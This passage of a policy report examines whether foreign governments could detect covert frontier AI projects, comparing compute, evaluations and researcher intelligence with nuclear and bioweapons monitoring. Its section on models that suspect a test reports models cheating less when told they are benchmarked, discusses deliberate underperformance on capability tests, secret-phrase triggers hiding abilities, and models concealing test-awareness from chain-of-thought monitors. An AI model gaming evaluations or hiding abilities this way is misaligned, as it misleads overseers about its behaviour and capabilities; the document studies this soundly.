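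Nine of the 36 advances took very little computation, although some of those nine needed many chips for a short time. For example, the developers of ZeRO, a method that saves memory by dividing the data structures used to train a model among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts, including cooling. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

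Barnett's figures understate the computing power the research used. He counted the experiments in the published papers, so he missed failed attempts and many later tests on larger models. He also had no access to the methods that companies keep secret. The speed of the hardware used to develop a new advance has roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the median advance in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A site of that size would still be hard to spot from above.

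### The largest gains may need large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that a small cluster is not enough. The researchers started with a small modern Transformer, replaced its recent improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

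Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Extending these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule, and about 2.6 for everything else included in the estimate. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88 percent of the overall gain.

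The extrapolation is the weak point because, as Epoch AI notes, the researchers trained very small models and extended the results across about five orders of magnitude. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had been following the older advice, which is uncertain for many models.

People who have built large models report that small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Scher cites similar remarks by Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that an idea could look useless in a small test but prove valuable in a large one. In both cases, a developer has to pay for large experiments to find out.

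*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates extreme dependence on scale with a simple formula. Researchers usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In the extreme case, capability instead equals T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 200 adds nothing more. In that case, a hidden project with few chips would gain nothing from the latest ideas until it had more compute.

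This would also make the formula C / gᵗ underestimate the compute a hidden project needs, and so overstate how easily the project could hide. The formula treats g as constant, but a shrinking project would lose some of the efficiency gains that had allowed it to shrink.

By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that although compute drove most progress at the frontier, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. The two results may be compatible, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or companies' private methods.

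The dependence on scale may also partly reflect the industry's priorities. Developers expected their budgets to keep growing, so they had reason to look for ideas that work best in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises this explanation, and Barnett thinks researchers with little compute would look for methods that suit smaller systems. A covert project would have a strong incentive to do so, but nobody has yet shown how much progress it could make that way.

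### What an observer could still detect

An algorithmic idea leaves no physical trace, but an outsider might detect the experiment that tests it. A trial on 1,000 H100-equivalents would probably go unnoticed. A trial on 50,000 would need about 50 MW, and a state without a commercial AI industry would have trouble explaining such a site. A large cloud company could run the same trial in a publicly known data center. Power readings might show that the chips were training a model, but not whether the model used a new method or whether the method worked.

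Large trials are most useful as a warning sign when a project is trying to lead the field. A follower can skip many of them because others have already run them and found out which ideas work. For example, any developer can now use the Transformer without testing whether it beats an LSTM.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments need to follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data as closely as they follow chips and data centers. It cites the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 model as an example of what they could otherwise miss. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few of them.

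Detection would become harder still if AI systems did most of the research. A government could run more copies of a model instead of recruiting specialists, and progress might speed up without any change to its buildings. Tadepalli modeled whether software improvements could feed on themselves while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed, and they did in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends heavily on a parameter, g, whose value is uncertain. An intelligence service that based its forecast on past values of g could therefore have far less warning time than it expected.

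### Capability without a new training run

A finished model can also perform better on hard problems if it computes for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can try several approaches and check the results. Once a developer has trained a model to work this way, whoever runs it can improve its performance by giving it more time.

Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with roughly ten times the training compute. For such tasks, a state could train a model with about a tenth of the compute and make up the difference by using more compute when it ran the model. An agreement that limited only training compute would not prevent this.

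Whether the extra computation is visible depends on how many copies of the model run at once. If one copy needs eight H100s, it can work on a problem for weeks while drawing about 8 kW. Ten thousand copies would need 80,000 H100s and about 80 MW. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computation, it would take a large cluster to run it that way. Analysts could find those clusters, but could not tell from outside what the model was working on.

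### Bomb designs and fissile material

Knowledge was hard to detect in weapons programs too, as with Iraq's bomb design work. But a design is useless without fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The uranium that Iraq declared it had enriched at Tarmiya contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as significant. Other governments could miss the design work and still have time to act if they found the enrichment plants.

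Chips play a similar part in AI. Even the best algorithm needs them, and few companies can make them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, but that a developer with more chips could always build a better model. He concluded that better algorithms make it more important to keep advanced chips from rivals. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such controls, but his argument is sound for the race at the frontier.

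Tracking computing hardware is a weaker check on a fixed dangerous capability. Better designs can reduce the material a bomb needs, but only within physical limits, and nuclear inspectors have never faced a requirement that fell by a factor of three or ten every year.

Fissile material is also rare outside a small number of guarded sites, whereas companies already own chips equal to about 20.2 million H100s, enough for about 200 projects of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate and g were 3, it could support about 11,000 such projects after two years. Each project would then need less than 0.01 percent of the world's chips, compared with 0.5 percent today. Most of the chips would be in use for ordinary work, but investigators could not count accurately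 enough to notice that so small a share was missing.

A trained model is also easier to duplicate than a bomb, because a state only has to copy a file rather than obtain more fissile material. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch a government hand over enriched uranium, but Barnett doubts that they could ever confirm that it had deleted every copy of a model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a published method.

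Even control over the chip supply could weaken. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models require less compute, older and simpler chips could be enough, and a state might be able to make those in a secret factory. The factory would still be larger and easier to find than the computing site it supplied.

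## Capabilities that show only when a model is tested

An improved algorithm leaves no physical trace, and neither does the ability a model gains from it. A nuclear test, by contrast, shakes the ground and may release radioactive particles, as the Soviet Union's first test did in 1949. An AI developer can test a model thousands of times without outsiders noticing.

### How foreign instruments detect a nuclear test

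An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Both send out seismic waves, but an explosion usually produces strong compression waves, which pass through the earth's interior, and comparatively weak waves along the surface. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and they estimate the explosion's size from the strength of the waves.

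Satellites are used to detect the flash of an explosion in the open air, and air samplers collect radioactive particles and gases, some of which can seep out of an underground test. The US National Nuclear Security Administration devoted $170 million to space-based detection in fiscal year 2020, almost a third of its monitoring budget, according to the National Academies.

These methods had serious limits in the early 1960s, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, which would have required inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted seven. Daley points out that seismologists had not supplied either number. Each government was judging how much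 uncertainty it could accept, and both knew that inspectors could also spy. The two sides disagreed about other matters too, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

A state can also muffle an underground test by exploding the device in a large cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. The air in the cavity cushions the blast, so less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. In 1966 American scientists tried this with a 380-ton explosion in a cavity that an earlier, larger explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than they would have been in solid salt. At that ratio, a 1,000-ton explosion would produce seismic waves like those from an explosion of about 14 tons.

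A state cheating this way would need suitable rock and would have to hide the digging and contain the radioactive gas. Daley recalls that opponents of a test ban assumed all this was easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

A state can also avoid detection by not testing. The National Academies note that some weapons may enter a stockpile untested, depending on their design and how much risk their makers will tolerate. The United States had never tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A state that skips testing to stay hidden is less sure that its weapon works. AI developers do not face this tradeoff, since they can test a model as thoroughly as they like in private.

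### Finding out what a model can do

Nobody can yet read a full list of a model's abilities from its weights. To learn whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, someone has to give it a network, suitable tools and enough time, and then check how far it got. Inspectors couldn't learn the result by measuring the chips' power use, because the chips draw about as much power when the model fails as when it succeeds.

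The result also depends on how well the tester can draw out a model's abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, verified the higher score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

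The setup can change which developer appears to be ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A foreign analyst who used only that setup would have ranked Anthropic's model first without knowing that OpenAI's could get a perfect score with a different setup. It's unclear how well Fable 5.2 would do with a setup built for it.

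Testers can also miss a capability if they make too few attempts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), two government bodies that test leading models, jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have a 73 percent chance of seeing only failures.

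Commercial safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. The two institutes tested their American comparison models with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal is little evidence of whether a model could do the task. An ordinary customer, or a foreign intelligence officer posing as one, gets the version with safeguards and may mistake a refusal for an inability.

### Why developers learn late

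Training makes a model better at a huge range of tasks at once, without the developer adding each ability separately. The developer finds out about a particular ability when someone tests for it.

In the fall of 2026, for example, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. OpenAI had to run the model to find out which ones, and it also had to check the answers. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error.

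Abilities can also appear after a developer has finished its own tests, because users invent better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Even a spy who copied the developer's internal test results would find nothing in them about abilities that the developer had not looked for or had failed to draw out.

When a country tests a nuclear weapon, its designers and foreign seismologists learn from the same explosion, though the designers learn much more. With AI, even the company that trained a model may not convincingly demonstrate one of its abilities until months after training ends.

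### Models that suspect a test

Testers want to know how a model will perform in real use, but many recent models can recognize when they are being tested. They sometimes write this in their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model produces before its answer. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that the company Neo Research had found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier and were now close to American ones.

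When a model recognizes a test, this matters most if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

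In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

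OpenAI researchers found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose substantially raised its score if the description was right and lowered it if the description was wrong.

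The two results may be compatible, because the line in peralice's experiment announced a test and also hinted at what the test measured. If so, a tester cannot correct for the problem by always assuming that models behave better when watched.

Realistic tests can make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated research work at an AI company. Older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did little better than chance at telling the simulation from real use, but newer models may do better.

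Most of this research concerns whether models behave safely, and it is much less clear how often models score lower on tests of ability because they suspect they are being tested. A model that deliberately did badly on a test of hacking or biology could mislead a foreign analyst into thinking a rival was further behind than it was. A government could also train a model to hide an ability from anyone who did not supply a secret phrase.

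Testers often rely on a model's chain of thought to notice that it suspects a test, so they need access to that chain of thought. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to get better at hiding that they have recognized a test. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. A foreign intelligence service that sees only a closed model's final answers has even less evidence of whether the model suspects a test.

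### The models that companies keep to themselves

Tests of publicly available models don't measure the capabilities of restricted ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI estimated in June that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Until then, for about two months, a foreign government that tested only publicly available models would have underestimated Anthropic's capabilities.

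A restricted model can also improve without changing its name, so its announcement can soon be out of date. UK AISI, which had access to Mythos Preview, tested a newer version about a month after the April announcement. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the simulated attack later used to test Kimi K3 in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

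Even friendly governments depend on the developer's consent to test a model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Governments can also restrict access. In June, Axios reported that the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after which Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Axios suggested that American companies might become warier of showing off their best models.

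Outsiders first learned of Claude Mythos in late March 2026, before its announcement, when Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left in a publicly accessible data store. OpenAI, by contrast, publicized its mathematics model and published results that anyone could check. About 45 percent of its October papers came with code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. A verified proof is a little like the radioactive debris of 1949 in that it settles whether somebody has succeeded, but it does not show how much computation the model used or how many attempts failed. A state with a covert project would have no reason to publish such proofs, and it could use its model for hacking or weapons research without producing any.

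### When a rival publishes the model itself

Open-weight models are the best reason to think that governments can judge a rival's AI more accurately than they ever judged its nuclear weapons. American officials can examine a leading Chinese AI model by downloading it. In 1974, by contrast, the CIA used a specially built ship to lift a sunken Soviet submarine that had carried nuclear missiles, and much of the wreck broke away on the way up from the Pacific floor.

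Analysts who have a model's weights can run it on their own chips, give it secret tasks and repeat a test whenever somebody finds a better way to draw out its abilities. They can also read its chain of thought, study its internal activity and train it further to remove its refusals. They can do all this without the developer's consent or knowledge, and the developer cannot take the model back. By contrast, a seismologist who detects a bomb test gets one brief signal and cannot repeat the test.

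Officials can learn a lot by testing a model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented Nvidia chips and tested it on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running the model correctly.

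To combine the scores, CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model therefore has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts θ to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving.

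CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models that were only two months old. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests:

| Test | Availability of the tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
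| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI's selection from an outside training platform | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs into other languages) | Private | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Not public, though some outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on the public tests but fell far behind on the private ones. A developer can prepare a model for public tests deliberately, or the questions can end up in its training data unintentionally. But the gap was even larger on the hacking test, whose tasks came from an existing platform, so DeepSeek V4 may be weaker at some kinds of work. Differences also look smaller when scores are high. Moving from 90 to 96 percent multiplies the odds of success by 2.7.

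Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The two institutes published a narrower assessment of it a week later, before the weights were available for download. They ran only some of their usual hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

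The simulated corporate network contained about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack only once, but the institutes still concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

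First impressions of the model had been much better. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building the visible part of websites. Both results can be correct, because the model was among the best in the world at one kind of programming and far behind at another. A government therefore has to decide which abilities it fears before it can say how close a rival is.

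### How far the evaluations can be trusted

Government testers may have an interest in the result. An earlier CAISI evaluation, published in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When it was published, the US Commerce Secretary said it was clear that "American AI dominates," according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But other researchers can download the same models and repeat the public tests. Before the Iraq war, few people outside government could examine the aluminum tubes, and nobody could independently check Curveball's story.

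Other testers get different answers. UK AISI put the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These estimates cover different models, tasks and dates, but they are much closer together than the American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

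Test results also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis placed Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro three points behind the best American model on its general index, according to 박 (2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). Less than two weeks later, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reported that new tests by the same company suggested Chinese open-weight models were weaker than people had thought.

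A report from the American think tank CNAS, published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), proposed that the Commerce Department assess the national security risks of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Testers could run a fixed set of benchmarks in that period, but would have little time to try different setups or train the model further. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

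Even a perfect evaluation of a published model would give no warning before the capability existed. By the time CAISI can download a model, so can everyone else. The evaluation also cannot reveal what the developer has kept back. CAISI's estimate of eight months compares publicly released models. Suppose the best private American model is *a* months ahead of the best public one, and the best private Chinese model is *b* months ahead of its public counterpart. The real gap is then

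8 + a − b months.

The United States leads by 11 months if *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, but by only 3 months if *a* is 1 and *b* is 6. American officials can ask their own companies about *a*, but they cannot find *b* by testing anything China has published. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers privately had something "really, really good."

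## Researchers as sources: publications, hiring and defectors

A developer's staff know about its unreleased models. An intelligence service can learn from them by following what they publish, who hires them and whether they travel, or by persuading one of them to talk. Both methods worked against weapons programs. In 1942 a Soviet physicist worked out from the journals in a library that the Americans were building an atomic bomb, and Pasechnik later revealed a network of laboratories that satellites could not identify.

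### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940, Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck. Two years later, as a Soviet air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to his discovery. He found no responses, and leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. Flyorov concluded that they were studying it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay.

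He was right, but physicists had begun withholding results before the American bomb project started. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. A French team refused, and its paper that April convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began persuading American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to hold back. The government took no part. The papers describing the discovery of plutonium did not appear in *Physical Review* until April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

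President Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser to go ahead and explore a bomb until October 1941, the historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). An analyst who applied Flyorov's reasoning at the end of 1940 would have reported an American bomb project about ten months too early. The missing papers were good evidence that American physicists considered fission dangerous, weaker evidence of a government program, and no evidence of its size or progress.

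The Soviet government already had a better source than Flyorov's letter. In October 1941, six months before he wrote it, a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report, which concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Holloway says that nothing came of the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, apparently suspected that the British had planted it. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after other information arrived about German work on a bomb, so it's unclear how much Flyorov's letter influenced him.

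The physicists had protected at least one valuable result before Breit set up his committee. Enrico Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Szilard wanted the figure withheld. Fermi thought this was absurd, but their colleague George Pegram finally asked him to keep it secret. German scientists measured the same quantity wrongly, so they gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it.

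### Whether silence would expose an AI project

Flyorov could draw a conclusion from silence because physicists normally published, but AI companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, said in a July 2025 podcast (Hoover Institution, 2025) that most American AI companies did not publish their findings or let employees say what they were doing. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had just surprised Washington, had published its methods and model weights, though not its training data. Someone who applied Flyorov's test that summer would have suspected nearly every leading American developer of running a covert project, but not DeepSeek.

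A change in researchers' habits is more informative than a lack of publications alone. If a dozen specialists at different universities stop publishing within a few months, drop out of conferences and have no identifiable new employer, commercial secrecy is a less convincing explanation. Even so, they may have joined an unannounced startup. A government that knows analysts are watching could also tell its scientists to keep publishing minor results, much as Indian engineers returned their vehicles to the usual places each morning before the 1998 nuclear tests.

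An international ban on some kinds of AI research would make silence even harder to interpret, because researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too. Scher suggests requiring high-risk organizations to submit results to inspectors before publication. Outside analysts would still notice only that papers were missing, since the inspectors alone would know what they contained.

Analysts usually learn more from what researchers do publish. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, two Soviet physicists used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee working in England, to calculate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. In AI, Zegart recalls that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 surprised investors and the CIA but none of the AI faculty at a Stanford meeting, who had been following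 the company for a couple of years. Her evidence is a conversation held afterward, when it is easy to claim foresight, but the professors had been reading papers that were also available to intelligence analysts.

### How many people would know

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. He estimates that counting only technical staff at the leading companies would give thousands, while counting every software engineer and chip company employee would give tens of millions.

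| Group | Number of people | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | About 125,000 at its peak | Mostly construction and plant workers |
| German bomb project | About 1,000 | Everyone involved |
| Soviet bomb project, early 1945 | About 1,000 or fewer | Mostly laboratory staff |
| Soviet bomb project, 1951 | More than 600,000 | About half in uranium mining and prospecting |
| Iraqi calutron program | About 27,000 | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers |
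| Biopreparat | More than 30,000 | Staff of research institutes and factories |
| Frontier AI, worldwide | Thousands to tens of thousands | Researchers at all developers together |
| DeepSeek | 356 | Authors credited on its seven main papers |

The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat were each a single program, while Scher's estimate covers the whole world. One covert AI project would need only a small part of that total. DeepSeek's author list is about a hundredth the size of Biopreparat's workforce. An AI project also depends on construction workers and chip factory workers, but they can do their jobs without knowing what the chips will compute.

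Holloway's figures for the Soviet project show how much a workforce can grow when a project leaves the laboratory. In May 1945 the project's leaders asked for another 400 people. Six years later about 200,000 people were mining uranium for the project in Eastern Europe alone, more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 were working on construction sites. The laboratories and plants employed about 100,000. By then a foreign intelligence service had far more potential informants, though few of the miners could have explained how a bomb was designed. AI projects don't need their own workforce to grow this much because they can buy chips from a commercial industry.

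A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If *n* people understand a project's purpose, and each has an independent chance *p* of giving a usable report to a foreign government in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 percent, a project with 3,000 such people has a 95 percent chance of exposure within a year. The chance is 26 percent with 300 people and 3 percent with 30.

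Those values of *p* may be much too high for a police state. Biopreparat operated for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected. If it employed 30,000 people throughout, that is one senior defector in 480,000 person-years. Most employees knew only their own part of the program, and few could leave the country. But the Soviet case shows that a large staff may not expose a secret quickly.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

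The most detailed public data on the staff of a Chinese AI developer come from its own papers. Zegart and Johnston wrote software that traces each author's affiliations over time, which reveals moves between countries that a list of current employers would miss. Their April 2025 paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, reported that 24 percent of DeepSeek's contributors had ties to the United States, and that 63 percent of those had spent just one year there.

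Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers two more papers. The number of authors grew from 223 to 356 despite stricter criteria for inclusion. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 (about 30 percent) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. This group was the most cited, and most of its members now work in China. Of all contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. A long stay in the United States did not make a researcher more likely to remain there, but only 13 people had stayed five years or more, too few to establish much.

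An American service that wants human sources would obviously start with the 80. Their former supervisors and classmates can describe their expertise and character, and perhaps still write to them. But these acquaintances are widely scattered. According to Zegart, the 49 researchers with American experience in the first study had gone to 65 institutions in 26 states, some of them to medical or bioengineering programs. The 145 who never left China are harder to reach, since a foreign officer would have to approach them inside the country or on a trip abroad. Ten of the 145 belong to the team of 31 who appear on all seven papers and probably know the most.

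The open record also has a growing gap. In the first study, the researchers found no useful data on 22 of 223 authors, or about 10 percent. In the update, 85 of 356 had no known affiliation, or 24 percent. Changes in method may explain part of the increase, but people who join a company early in their careers have little history to trace. The approach also depends on DeepSeek crediting its staff by name. A covert project would have no reason to do so, and DeepSeek could stop at any time.

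These figures weaken the common assumption that China's best AI researchers have mostly passed through American universities, but they cover only one company and don't show where the world's leading AI researchers work in general. Zegart adds that the United States relies more heavily than China on foreign talent in science and engineering. Many people in American laboratories therefore have colleagues and relatives abroad, which gives foreign intelligence services more relationships to exploit, although such ties are not evidence of spying.

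### Travel permits and a blocked sale

China has begun to restrict foreigners' access to its AI researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long imposed such limits on executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

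New national rules that took effect in China on September 15 allow officials to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules and endangered China's industrial or technological security. People who commit offenses abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define such offenses vaguely (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

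Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the limits now covered some families. According to a summary of that report by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives needed approval even for short trips. The measures were not a complete ban, and it was unclear how many families they affected.

The rule on families may hurt recruitment the most. Pasechnik could defect because his work took him to France. An AI researcher who gets permission for a similar trip may now have to leave a spouse and children behind, where the authorities can punish them. Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but a foreign government cannot shelter relatives who are unable to leave.

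China has also stopped at least one AI company from moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had shifted its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Its employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore office when Beijing blocked the deal, according to The Spectator Australia's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026). The authorities did not say which law the sale had broken, and they kept the two founders from leaving China.

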